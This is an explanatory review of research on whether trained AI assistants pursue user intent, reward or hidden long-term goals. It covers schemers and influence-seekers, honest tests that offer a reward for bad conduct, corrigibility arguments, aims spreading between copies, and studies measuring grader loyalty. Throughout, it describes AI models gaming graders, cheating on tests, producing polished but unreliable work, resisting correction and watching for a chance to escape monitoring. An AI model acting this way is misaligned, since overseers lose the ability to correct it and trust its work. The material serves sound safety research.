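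Carlsmith also considers a more direct defence, in which the model arranges its own workings so that any change to its aim would ruin its performance, which keeps training from changing the aim. The model would need precise knowledge of its own aims and a way to stop training from removing the arrangement. Carlsmith thinks this would be hard for any model that isn't far more capable than humans.

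### When the means becomes the end

The activity that once served the bricklayer's original aim replaces that aim. Redwood Research makes a similar argument about schemers. A schemer has to reason that it should perform well only because this serves its long-term goal, and that it should stop when it no longer does. Training never uses the part about stopping, so that reasoning, if it formed at all, may disappear from disuse and leave a fitness-seeker. Carlsmith describes one way this could happen. A model might store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it each time, and training could then strengthen the stored conclusion and remove the goal that led to it.

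Reasoning from a distant goal also uses computation that the model could apply to the task. Carlsmith makes a rough estimate for a network that performs at most 10,000 sequential steps per input. If getting from a long-term goal to the decision to seek reward takes ten of these steps, the schemer loses about 0.1% of its computation. Training can, however, give a schemer a simpler goal, because many different goals would make it perform well. But a capable model already has concepts such as honesty, and Carlsmith estimates that representing one, or pointing a goal at it, takes at most 0.0001% of a very large model's parameters. A saving that small seems unlikely to make up for the lost computation.

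The estimate compares two different resources, and Carlsmith calls it initial and hazy. A model that reasons in parallel, or that stores its conclusions, would lose less. Hubinger and colleagues also allow that the extra burden may be negligible on complex tasks. If developers don't train hard enough for a 0.1% difference to matter, the argument is weak in either direction. Watching for a safe moment to break away might be a larger burden. Carlsmith compares it to planning a coup in a surveillance state whose police constantly set traps and control much of the information people receive.

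Carlsmith mentions another disadvantage of working from a distant goal, but gives it little weight. Someone who loves stacking bricks will probably do it better than an equally able person who stacks them to pay for something else, because the first person's tastes and attention are all directed at the bricks.

These arguments concern schemers, but much the same reasoning applies to an assistant that follows intent only because this earns reward. If the grader always agreed with the user, the assistant would never need to consider dropping a request to get more reward. That consideration might fade, and following the request might become an end in itself. But if a test is faulty, an assistant that remembers it is pursuing reward will satisfy the test instead of the user, and training will strengthen that pursuit rather than let it fade. An accurate grader may therefore help make following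 intent an end in itself, as well as avoid teaching particular hacks. However, the argument doesn't show how fast an unused aim would disappear, and one that places almost no burden on the model might last a long time.

### What fitness-seekers do when grading stops

When graders are imperfect, a model is more likely to learn to pursue some form of success in training than the user's intent as a means to its other goals. Redwood Research distinguishes several kinds of fitness-seeker by what they pursue.

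A typical reward-seeker wants a high reward for the current episode. An episode covers only the actions that share a reward, so it can be just part of a conversation. If developers score a model's report on its own work separately from the work, the report is a new episode. A reward-seeker could then cheat on the task and truthfully admit it in the report, if honesty earns more reward there.

A narrower kind cares only about the *return* on its present action, the quantity that reinforcement learning uses to strengthen or weaken that action:

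Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. Language models often receive a single reward at the end of a task, so the return on every action is the same as the reward for the episode, and the two kinds of model behave alike. Redwood Research thinks the narrower kind might be safer, because a single action is not enough to take control of anything and different actions need not be coordinated.

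An *influence-seeker* wants to be the system that does the work after release, even if that means giving up reward. It might be what remains of a schemer that has lost its long-term goal. Another possible motive is apparent success, where the model wants everything to look good to its developers so that they never find a reason to fix it. Redwood Research expects this motive to appear alongside others that make the model useful.

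A reward-seeker's behaviour is the hardest of these to predict when nobody is scoring the work. It may keep acting as if a grader were there. But Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes its behaviour as largely undetermined, perhaps even from the model's own point of view, if it has overwhelming evidence that its developers have stopped training it and that nothing in its situation counts as reward. It could then fall back on its other motives, which might be good ones. For example, a slightly virtuous reward-seeker could do better safety research once it was sure that nobody was scoring it.

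An influence-seeker would keep writing good median functions as long as bad ones could get it replaced. Its good conduct depends on the developers' power to replace it, so it would be dangerous if it got a chance to remove that power. Redwood Research adds that a deployed influence-seeker with no further training ahead already has most of what it wanted in the short term. Even a faint interest in longer-term influence might then start to guide its decisions.

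If a model seeks apparent success, the quality of its work depends on whether anyone will check it. If the user will read the code and try it on a few lists, the code will pass those checks. Where checking is difficult, the work may be polished but unreliable. Redwood Research expects fitness-seekers in general to produce such work and compares it to a Potemkin village. It expects AI safety research to suffer more than research on making AI more capable, because experiments and benchmarks expose poor capabilities work sooner.

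### Offering a reward for bad conduct

Removing the grader would not distinguish an influence-seeker from an intent-follower, because both would keep doing good work. An honest test, in which developers credibly offer the model a reward for bad conduct, distinguishes some of the candidates. Carlsmith contrasts it with a trap, in which developers trick a model into believing that it can misbehave unobserved, though a capable model may see through this. In an honest test, developers tell the model the truth and try to make revealing its aim its best option. For example, they could give the model control over everything that sets its reward, inside an isolated environment, and see whether it sets the reward to the maximum.

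| Model | Likely response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intent-follower | Declines | The developers don't want the act |
| Reward-seeker | Accepts | It cares about this episode's reward and not about what follows |
| Influence-seeker | Declines | Accepting could get it retrained or withdrawn |
| Seeker of apparent success | Probably declines | Accepting would look bad |
| Schemer | Probably declines | It expects to gain more by waiting |

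Acceptance is therefore much more informative than refusal. But a model that follows intent could reasonably take an offer of reward as a sign that the developers want the act, so the offer has to make clear that they don't.

Developers would have to make other offers to tell the refusers apart. Redwood Research suggests that an influence-seeker might give evidence of its motive in exchange for a harmless, lasting role, such as reviewing code alongside other AIs. This would work only if the role satisfied it. A schemer is harder to tempt, because nobody knows what it wants. Carlsmith proposes offering general resources, such as a secure computing cluster for the model to use as it likes, but concedes that a schemer might still prefer to wait for something better.

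Such an offer works only if the model believes it. A reward-seeker may suspect that the developers will interrupt it as soon as it accepts and then train the behaviour away. Redwood Research suggests that developers could build a reputation for honesty or train the model to trust them, though these measures might not be enough. The reward must also be the kind the model cares about. Carlsmith notes that a model that wants training to reinforce its behaviour gains nothing from the offer if the developers will train against whatever it does in the test. Training against acceptance could also teach the next reward-seeker to decline such offers only because it no longer believes them.

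### Whether intent-following repairs itself

Christiano (2017) argues in *Corrigibility* that an assistant wanting to serve its overseer, but with only a rough idea of the overseer's wishes, can still predict that the overseer would like it to have a better one. Such an assistant might therefore help the overseer improve it. It would accept corrections, and if it helped build a successor, it would try to give the successor the overseer's preferences rather than its own. On this view, small errors would do no lasting damage, so designers would only have to get close to the right aim.

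The agent in the off-switch game stops deferring once it has nothing left to learn, but Christiano's assistant switches off because its overseer wants it to, however much it already knows. It takes little insight to predict that the overseer wants the assistant to switch off, or that people don't want an assistant to lie to them, and both predictions should get easier as systems become more capable.

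The argument requires the assistant's goal to be satisfying the overseer's present wishes, including the wish to be able to correct it. Christiano contrasts this with an agent that shares the overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only because doing so serves those values. If the two sets of values differ even slightly, the agent and the overseer become adversaries. Christiano expects the same problem in assistance games whenever the machine's method of inferring values leads to different conclusions from those the person would reach on reflection.

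In the median function example, the argument applies to an assistant that wrongly believes the user wants the lower of the two middle values, because that assistant would want to know about its mistake. It doesn't apply to a reward-seeker that has found a faulty test, since repairing the test could only reduce its reward. It also doesn't fully apply to an assistant that aims for the user's approval. That assistant would try to learn more accurately what the user approves of, but this brings it no closer to the user's intent where the user can't tell good work from bad.

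*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) starts from the less hopeful premise that many partly learned goals give an AI a reason to avoid further updates. It offers a way to change nearly any goal so that the AI accepts updates without performing worse. The method uses predictions of the reward an action would bring if the AI could prevent updates without penalty. An AI that chooses actions by these predictions gains nothing by actually resisting updates. As with the off-switch theorems, developers would still need to train a network to have such a goal.

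Christiano says that the argument mostly applies in situations like those in training, and relies on other methods, mainly adversarial training, to make the assistant's predictions dependable elsewhere. Gillen (2025) argues in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* that this leaves out the hardest part. Gillen compares AI developers to a shipbuilder who can test a new cargo ship only on a lake, but has to promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The lake tests reveal leaks and bad handling, which the builder soon fixes. The remaining weaknesses appear only under stresses that the lake can't produce, so the builder needs a theory of waves and wear to find them.

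In Gillen's comparison, the storm stands for the situation of an AI that has run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. Developers have no theory for predicting how today's training will affect its behaviour by then. Training against the bad behaviour they see in tests may hide its cause instead of removing it.

On Christiano's account, the assistant should warn its developers about such weaknesses. Gillen replies that the assistant is in much the same position as its developers, because an AI that would give up its deference after enough thought can't reliably know this beforehand. Some of Gillen's examples apply directly to an AI whose aim refers to a picture of the overseer. If the picture stays crude while the AI grows more capable, the AI will easily win arguments against the imagined overseer. If the AI consults the picture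 only when it thinks the overseer knows more, it will eventually stop consulting it. And if the picture is detailed enough to include the overseer's blind spots, the AI can limit itself to avoiding what the overseer would notice.

Gillen concludes that fixing faults as they appear will almost certainly fail eventually, though each repair improves the odds a little. Gillen also admits that people who search for imaginative ways a system could fail may overestimate the danger. The examples show that deference could break down, but not how often it would. By Carlsmith's lower standard, early systems of roughly human ability need to behave well only in the situations they will face, which people can limit. Gillen's objection applies most to systems that developers let redesign themselves, and much less to an assistant that writes functions.

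### How new aims could spread

Reflection could change a model's aims even if they were acceptable at release. Redwood Research suggests several ways this could start. Developers might give a model a task so ambitious that it develops large aims of its own. A model that has covered up one fault may have to hide the cover-up too, leaving it with more and more to lose if discovered. A model that seeks reward but finds none available may start to reason about what else to pursue. A model that has escaped monitoring would have time to reflect and would already be in conflict with its developers.

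Such a change might need to happen in only one of many running copies, which could then pass its new aim to others through shared memory, messages or code. Redwood Research expects ambitious long-term aims to spread better than short-term ones, because a model with a long-term aim benefits from recruiting others to it, while a model that wants reward for its current task gains little from what other copies want. As a precedent, it cites a period when a stray trait spread and Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, often called itself "Mecha-Hitler". That trait was a way of talking, not a plan, so the episode is evidence that traits can spread between copies but not that ambitious aims would.

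An assistant that follows intent as an end can predict that its overseers would not want it to adopt another copy's aim, which gives it a reason to refuse the aim and report the attempt. A reward-seeker would report the attempt only if it expected the report to raise its reward. This protection is weaker when the new aim comes from the assistant's own reasoning, because it may mistake the change for a better understanding of what its overseers want. Redwood Research therefore recommends that developers keep auditing a model's aims after release instead of relying on earlier tests.

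## How far trained instruction-following carries over to new tasks

An assistant that follows human intent as an end in itself should keep doing so in tasks it didn't see in training. Researchers have tested whether a model can carry out kinds of instructions that its training didn't cover and, separately, whether it still follows an instruction that conflicts with something else it learned.

A coding assistant trained mostly on Python might write a correct median function in a less familiar programming language. That would be evidence about how it handles new kinds of instruction, but not about how it handles conflicts between what the user wants and the usual way of doing a task. A request for the lower middle value in lists of even length would test a small conflict, because it departs from the usual definition of the median. Neither result would distinguish a model that follows the user's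 intent from one that seeks reward and expects a grader to check its work.

### Early evidence

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which simply continued whatever text it received, into an assistant called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's own attempts. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings and used it for reinforcement learning. Nearly all the training instructions were in English and very few involved code, but InstructGPT wrote a story in French when a French prompt asked for one, and it could answer questions about a short program. GPT-3 responded to the same French prompt with more story prompts. GPT-3 could do such tasks if users worded their prompts carefully, so training seems to have brought out an ability it already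 had.

Ouyang and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had generalised the notion of following instructions, but they did not measure this generalisation and chose the example prompts by hand. The examples are evidence about new kinds of instruction, and hardly any involve a conflict. The one hint of a conflict is discouraging. InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages, perhaps because nearly all its training answers were in English.

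A year earlier, Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, had given reasons to doubt that models use instructions as people do. They trained models on a small number of labelled examples to judge whether one sentence implied another, and combined the sentences with more than 30 different prompts. Some prompts described the task correctly. Others described a different task, such as deciding whether the text was sports news, or were irrelevant, like a remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long.

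Irrelevant text worked as well as proper instructions for every model. Most models did worse with at least one of the two kinds of misleading instructions the researchers tried, but GPT-3 did about equally well with both. The models did much worse when the prompt contained only the task's two sentences, so they weren't simply ignoring the rest of the text. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) repeats this point and notes that the comparison relies on an assumption about how people use instructions.

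The labels always rewarded judging implication, whatever the instruction said, so a model that disregarded a misleading instruction was doing what its training favoured. A test without labelled examples gives stronger evidence, because nothing in it rewarded the model for answering a different question. T0++, which was trained on hundreds of written prompts but none for this task, was asked whether a sentence was grammatical. Its answers matched the correct answers about implication 78% of the time, the same rate as with a proper instruction. If it had judged grammar, it would have matched only 52.7% of the time. However, Webson and Pavlick acknowledge that accuracy can't distinguish a model that misunderstands an instruction from one that understands it and doesn't comply.

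### The GENIES study

*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, by Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), is the most systematic early study. As with the reporter trained on simple cases, the hope is that a reward model trained only on tasks people can judge will also reward instruction-following on tasks they can't.

To test this, the researchers converted LLaMA, an openly available language model, into a reward model that reads an instruction and two responses and picks the one that follows the instruction better. They trained it on a few hundred examples of one kind and tested it on another. They built 69 such pairs of training and test sets, called distribution shifts. Most change the task a great deal, for instance from easy problems to hard ones or from English to Spanish. The rest test for specific mistakes, such as preferring a response because it flatters the user.

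A low score on Spanish instructions might only mean that the model knows little Spanish. The researchers therefore divided accuracy by an estimate of what the model was capable of:

scaled score = S / T

A reward model trained on Python problems picked the right response to 84% of US history questions, where guessing would be right half the time. Its scaled score, which is that accuracy divided by the accuracy after training on the history questions themselves, was 87%. This implies that training on the history questions gave an accuracy of about 97%.

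On the shifts that only changed the task, the scaled score averaged 85%. Training on ordinary Python even carried over to a made-up version of the language, with a scaled score of 96%. On the probing shifts, the average was 53%, about what guessing would achieve. These results show the range:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Accuracy when trained on the test task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Following an instruction despite a reward for disobeying | 46% | 92% |
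| Python | Preferring wrong answers when the instruction requests them | 42% | 95% |
| Python | Rejecting common misconceptions | 59% | 94% |
| Pattern puzzles | Avoiding typical human slips of logic | 13% | 100% |
| Pattern puzzles | Not pandering to the user | 94% | 97% |

Training carried over to new kinds of instruction when the task changed. On the probing shifts, where following the instruction conflicted with something else, the reward model often scored the other response higher. Larger models did better when only the task changed, but on average they did no better on the probing shifts.

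In a simplified example from the test with a reward for disobeying, the instruction is to name an animal that barks and not to answer in capitals, even though answering in capitals would earn $100. The reward models often preferred the response in capitals. But the maths-trained model's 46% is close to chance, so it didn't reliably prefer that response, and it seems to have had no firm rule about whether the instruction or the money should decide. The offer was also made to the imagined writer of the response, so the test measures how the reward model judges someone else's conduct, not whether money or reward would change how the model itself behaves.

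Clymer and colleagues built a benchmark from 15 of the hardest shifts and tried several ways of improving the results. The best method recorded the network's internal activity on good and bad responses, took the average difference between the two, and scored each new response by how well its activity lined up with that difference. Even this method did about as well as guessing, or worse, on 6 of the 15 shifts. On average across all 15, it raised the scaled score 12 percentage points above a simple baseline, while full use of the model's capability would have raised it by 48.

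That baseline picks whichever response the original LLaMA assigns a higher probability as text. The trained reward models made many of the same mistakes. They agreed with the baseline on 70% of test examples and picked the right response on only 66%. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to prefer responses that sound like a typical writer on the internet, who might well take the money or repeat a popular misconception.

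Clymer and colleagues found only weak support for this explanation in their own checks. Good responses in the training data were usually the more probable ones, so a reward model could have learned to use probability as a cue. If so, it should have copied the baseline's mistakes more often where the cue was more reliable in training, but this relationship was weak. When the researchers used training data in which the more probable response was usually wrong, the models' mistakes no longer matched the baseline's. They didn't become the opposite of the baseline's either, as they should have if the models had learned the reverse cue. Another possibility is that models learn features such as agreeableness more easily because these are common in the text they were first trained on, but the researchers say they have only weak evidence for this too.

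The failures were often easy to fix once the researchers knew about them. For most of the shifts they tried, replacing 6 of the 650 training examples with examples of the test task completely changed the result, much as moving the coin in 2% of levels helped the game-playing agent. One exception was a reward model trained on data where the better response was always shorter, which still favored short responses even when the longer response was better in a tenth of its examples. The fix also requires people to foresee the conflict and judge the responses, which they can't do on the tasks that motivated the study.

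All of this concerns reward models from 2023, the largest with about 30 billion parameters. A language model that writes its own answers may behave differently. A current reward model may too, because developers have since changed the models and their training a great deal.

### Practising on some constraints and testing on others

Developers often measure instruction-following with IFEval, a test with 25 kinds of constraint that a short program can check, such as a maximum number of sentences. By 2025 even some very small models scored above 80%. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test whether this skill extends to 58 new kinds of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models in early 2025, scored below 50%. The researchers conclude that most models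 had overfitted to IFEval's constraints. Part of the gap may instead reflect difficulty, because they deliberately chose challenging constraints.

Training on some constraints did help a model follow new ones. Reinforcement learning on IFEval's constraints and 29 others, none of which appear in IFBench, raised the IFBench score of Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, from 25.5% to 44.6%. Varied training carried over best. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20 did worse than one whose training range included the test range. Combining several constraints in one prompt also helped. *VerIF* (2025) similarly reports that a model trained on five types of constraint improved on most types in IFEval, including some it hadn't practised.

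These scores measure whether a model can satisfy new kinds of constraint. The same training also led a model to put the constraints in a request ahead of the task itself. In one case, the user asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit, and required the response to include certain words and be at least 972 words long. The overtrained model filled its response with the required words in bold instead of solving the problem. The grader had checked only the constraints, so this response could earn full marks.

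Pyatkin and colleagues tried to correct this by adding a general reward model as a second grader. A response that satisfied a constraint earned a bonus if the reward model also rated it highly and lost half a point if it did not. The trained model's score on a test of general helpfulness recovered from 21.3 to 31.6, close to the 33.5 it had before the training. The researchers describe the loss in instruction-following as slight. That is fair for IFEval, where the score fell from 92.2% to 86.1%, but on IFBench it fell from 44.6% to 30%, erasing most of the gain from the training.

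Programs can't check some things users want, such as a friendly tone. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, trained models on such constraints without human labels or a stronger model as judge, though they still used GPT-4o to write the constraints. Suppose one prompt is to explain the median function, and a second adds that the tone should be friendly. The method counts the model's answer to the second prompt as friendly and its answer to the first as not friendly. The researchers train a reward model on many such pairs, then use it, along with programs for the checkable constraints, to train the original model.

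The gains carried over to new kinds of instruction, but most were modest. One 7-billion-parameter model gained 5 points on IFEval and at most 2.6 on five tests with constraints unlike those in training. A reasoning model gained 6.1 points on tasks for AI agents and 7.3 on long conversations, but did slightly worse at writing. The method assumes that a model already satisfies a constraint more often when the request includes it, so training mostly strengthens an existing ability. Because the method treats the model's own attempts as the standard, the reward model will also learn the model's mistakes, such as a wrong idea of what users mean by a friendly tone.

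### Instructions that go against a habit

*Inverse IFEval* (2025) directly tests whether models follow instructions that conflict with conventions they learned from imitating well-written responses. The models write their own answers to its 1,012 questions. For example, a model may have to write code without comments, give advice without lists or paragraph breaks, or deliberately answer a question wrongly.

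On the wrong-answer questions in English, OpenAI's o3-mini followed the instruction 94% of the time, Claude Opus 4 90%, GPT-5 75%, GPT-4.1 31% and DeepSeek-V3.1 0%. The low scores are unlikely to reflect a lack of ability, since a model that can answer a question correctly can presumably also answer it wrongly. Reasoning before answering seems to help. Two Qwen3 models that reason first scored 58% and 57%, while their counterparts without this step scored 22% and 14%. Models that answer immediately may be more likely to give the correct answer out of habit, although the two versions also differ in how their developers trained them.

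A model that refuses to give a wrong answer may still be following intent, because developers train models to be truthful and the model might put the developer's wishes ahead of the user's. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow intent on other tasks. The best model overall, o3, scored 76%, but METR found that telling it not to cheat made almost no difference on a task where cheating could raise its score. Instructions apparently change a model's stylistic habits more easily than they stop it from pursuing a high score.

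### Training that changes which policy shows

A model that follows every instruction in training may have learned a narrower rule, such as following instructions only on tasks that resemble the training tasks. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built models in which training strengthens such a rule. A *policy* gives the probability of each response to a prompt, and a conditional policy produces different behavior in different kinds of situation.

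The simplest experiment has two policies, Alice and Bob. Alice answers multiple-choice questions correctly if the prompt is labelled A and refuses if it is labelled B. Bob does the reverse. The researchers trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate both, until it introduced itself by each name about half the time. Then they used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model soon introduced itself as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original Gemma's 65%. On questions labelled B, accuracy fell from 40% to zero. Training on B instead had the opposite effect.

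The questions were identical apart from the label, so the model hadn't lost the ability to answer them. The result is evidence about conflicts between learned behaviors, because the model had learned a rule for refusing, and training on one label made the model follow that rule under the other. The researchers found the same pattern in models of up to 27 billion parameters, and when they used two different sets of questions instead of labels. They built the refusals in themselves and don't claim that ordinary language models contain such policies, so the experiments show that this kind of failure is possible but not how often it happens.

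Their mathematical model treats the language model as a mixture, in which policy i produces the response with probability wᵢ. Training leaves the policies alone and changes only these weights. Each weight depends on an underlying number ηᵢ, which changes at the rate

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ (rᵢ − R)

where rᵢ is the average reward that policy i earns on the training tasks and R is the average for the whole mixture. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every policy that earns less than the best one shrinks towards zero. What a policy does on other tasks doesn't appear in the equation at all.

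Neither Alice nor Bob answers under both labels, so training had no good policy to select. Suppose we add Carol, which always answers correctly. On questions labelled A, Carol earns exactly as much as Alice. If both always earn a reward of 1 and Bob earns 0, the equation gives these weights as training on A continues:

| | Alice | Carol | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 20% | 30% |
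| Later | 73% | 18% | 9% |
| Later still | 91% | 8% | 1% |

Alice pulls ahead of Carol only because it started with more weight. The researchers prove that, in general, among policies that earn the highest reward, a larger initial weight becomes a growing advantage. If Carol had started with more weight than Alice, Carol would have pulled ahead, so it could matter a great deal whether pretraining already favors intent-following. However, the effect depends on how the algorithm updates the policy. With the natural gradient, another standard method, Alice and Carol would keep their ratio of 5 to 2 while Bob's weight shrank toward zero.

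Adding questions labelled B to the training would give Carol the highest reward, and under the equation the other two would then die out. As with the GENIES failures, developers can add such tasks only if they have them and can grade them. In a larger version with six labels and 20 policies, each policy answered under three labels and refused under the other three. After training on three of the labels, the model got about 60% of the questions right under those labels and none right under the others.

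Some tasks don't exist yet when developers train a model. To imitate this, Barzdukas and colleagues labelled questions with years and gave the model three policies, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. The first policy was dominant at the start. Training on questions from 2025 made the second dominant, and training on questions from 2026 made the third dominant. Accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero throughout because none of the policies answered questions from that year. But after each round, a developer who tested the model only on the year just used for training would have concluded that the training had fixed the problem.

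## Testing whether a model follows its grader or its developer

When a model's grader and developer want the same thing, its answers don't show which one it follows, as with the four coding assistants. Tests of honesty and safety have the same problem, because a model has a reason to be honest as long as it expects honesty to score well. Højmark and colleagues therefore warn that a good score on such a test can't distinguish a model that will stay honest from one whose honesty depends on the grader.

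A faulty test creates a disagreement between the grader and the developer, but a model may satisfy the test out of habit. A more informative experiment keeps the task the same and changes only what the model believes about the grader. If the model then changes its answer, its belief about the grader must have influenced the answer. Højmark and colleagues, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, built their method on this idea.

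### Stating the preference in the prompt

The easiest way to change a model's belief is to tell it something in the prompt. The researchers tried this with short Python tasks, such as writing a function that picks out the names beginning with A. They added a note that the grader rewarded one coding style and that users, or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. Then they swapped the preferences. In one version, the styles were for-loops and list comprehensions, which build a list in a single line. Neither style makes the code more correct, so the main reason to choose one is to please whoever prefers it.

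To check the test, the researchers instructed models to serve the grader, users or leadership above all else, and the test correctly identified which one each model was serving. They then removed these instructions and compared two *checkpoints* (copies of a model saved at different points in training) from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 to be more capable, without any safety training.

Both checkpoints favoured the grader, so the test could detect reward-seeking, but it didn't clearly show which checkpoint did more of it. With the note in the user's message, the early checkpoint favoured the grader over users by 56 points and the late one by 69. With the note in the messages that companies use for standing instructions, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. Five other prompt-based tests were no clearer, with the early checkpoint scoring higher on two, the late one on two, and a tie on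 the fifth.

The researchers' main explanation is that models increasingly suspect they are being tested. It is odd for a request for a short function to come with a note about a conflict between a grader and a company's leadership. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model that had been through safety training, raised the possibility in one case that the note was a "trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI". A suspicious model may pick the users' style because it expects the evaluator to reward loyalty to users, so a reward-seeker can look like an intent-follower. When the note was in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader by 19 points in one comparison and 40 in the other. With an added one-line label that tends to make models question the purpose of a task, it went against the grader by 9 and 5 points.

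Such clear cases were rare in the o3 checkpoints. Far more often, the model speculated at length about the purpose of the task, which made it hard to tell why it chose as it did. The late checkpoint was also worse at following ordinary instructions in prompts, which would shrink its gaps whether it followed its grader or its developer. The researchers think the ranking is wrong partly because they expected reward-seeking to increase during training. If it didn't increase, the ranking needs no special explanation, and they concede that the models' written reasoning fits either view. In either case, the measurement is unreliable because one stray line can reverse it.

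Some of the most capable models now very often suspect that they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of the runs of one test. Anthropic's own automated audit linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the model's transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how that awareness changed those choices, so readers can't tell how far to discount its results.

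### Training the belief in beforehand

Højmark and colleagues avoid the suspicious note by giving the model the belief before the test starts. They use *synthetic document finetuning*, which continues a model's training on invented documents that treat some claim as true. The method has these steps:

1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's code grader gives higher scores to list comprehensions, and another in which users prefer for-loops.
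2. A language model breaks each description into separate facts and expands them into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers.
3. The researchers finetune one copy of the model on both sets of documents, so that it learns that the grader and users disagree.
4. They finetune a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
5. They give both copies the same coding tasks, with no mention of anyone's preferences, and count how often each copy writes comprehensions.

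The documents describe what people or graders prefer but never show an AI acting on those preferences, because the model might imitate the behaviour. The two sets contain the same number of documents, of equal length, so that the model doesn't train more on one than the other.

Early attempts that specified only one side's preference failed because the model used it to infer what others wanted. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an invented European Union rule that favoured comprehensions. The model inferred that leadership would want to comply, so it wrote comprehensions to please them. Similarly, an intent-following assistant that learns its grader rewards comprehensions may reasonably infer that users like them too. Adding documents that say users want the opposite prevents this inference.

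The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

Here f is a feature of the code, such as comprehensions, and R is the share of answers that have it. G is the grader, and D is the user or developer on the other side. With invented figures, four kinds of model might give these results:

| Model | Grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops | Grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions | Gap |
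|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 90% | 20% | +70 points |
| Follows users | 20% | 90% | −70 points |
| Writes comprehensions out of habit | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Never recalls the documents | 60% | 60% | 0 |

A general tendency to use comprehensions raises both rates, so it cancels out of the gap between them. A gap of zero could mean either that the model has no tendency to follow the grader's preference or that training failed to make the model recall that preference.

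The researchers averaged the gaps over three pairs of styles. The other two pairs were single against double quotation marks, and code that catches errors against code that stops when something goes wrong. Before averaging, they converted each rate R to *log-odds*, ln(R / (1 − R)). A rise from 50% to 59% and one from 90% to 99% are both 9 points, but the first multiplies the odds by about 1.4, a log-odds gap of 0.36, and the second multiplies them by 11, a gap of 2.40. Without this adjustment, a model that already used a style most of the time would look insensitive just because its rate had little room to rise.

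### Models with known loyalties

To test whether the gap reveals whom a model serves, the researchers needed models whose loyalties they already knew. They made three from gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model. They put the original model in workspaces where the files showed that users, the grader and leadership wanted different things, and told it which to serve. For each loyalty, they kept the runs in which the model did as told, rewrote its reasoning to present the loyalty as its own, and trained a new model on the results. When they asked the three models directly whom they served, the one loyal to the grader gave the intended answer 99% of the time, the one loyal to leadership 94% and the one loyal to users 82%.

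On short Python tasks, the method identified all three loyalties correctly. For example, the grader-loyal model favoured the grader over users by 81 points on comprehensions. On three other coding evaluations, the method also worked for the grader-loyal and leadership-loyal models, but the user-loyal model slightly favoured the grader.

Højmark and colleagues use these models to check their method, so a wrong result for one of them casts doubt on it. They attribute the error to the user-loyal model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and loyalty to users was the weakest of the three loyalties they trained. The user-loyal model still sided with users more than the original did on all four evaluations. Their explanation is reasonable, and it suggests that the method is better at detecting a change in loyalty than at identifying whom a model serves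 most. The loyalties also came from a small amount of imitation training, so they may be shallower than any a model acquires through long reinforcement learning.

The document training weakened the loyalties it was meant to reveal. The three models did what their intended party wanted in 67–72% of new workspace cases before the training and in only 37–46% afterwards, though they still sided with that party about three times as often as with either of the other parties. A small gap may therefore understate how loyal the original model was.

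### The trend during o3's training

The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints from the o3 run. They compared four *authorities*, their word for anyone whose preferences might guide the model: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. They expected the law to matter least, since it has no obvious connection to a coding task. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three styles and two directions.

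Each copy took 14 coding evaluations. The researchers had used four of these on the loyal models. In the other ten, the model wrote a little code while facing a dilemma, such as whether to falsify a compliance report or disable a monitoring system. For this comparison, the researchers scored only the style of the code, not the model's decision.

Averaged over all 14, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever authority was on the other side. The trend was much less even on individual evaluations. The table gives the estimated probability that the gap was larger at the late checkpoint:

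| Evaluation | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| Coding that requires breaking a promise | >99.9% | 99.4% | >99.9% |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 17.1% | 88.6% | >99.9% |
| Programming exercises in a realistic workspace | 65.8% | 80.6% | 59.8% |
| Average of all 14 | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% |

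On the ten added tasks, the probability exceeded 95% in 20 of 30 comparisons. The researchers don't know why some tasks show little growth. Those tasks may prompt less reward-seeking, or the model may recall the documents less often while working on them.

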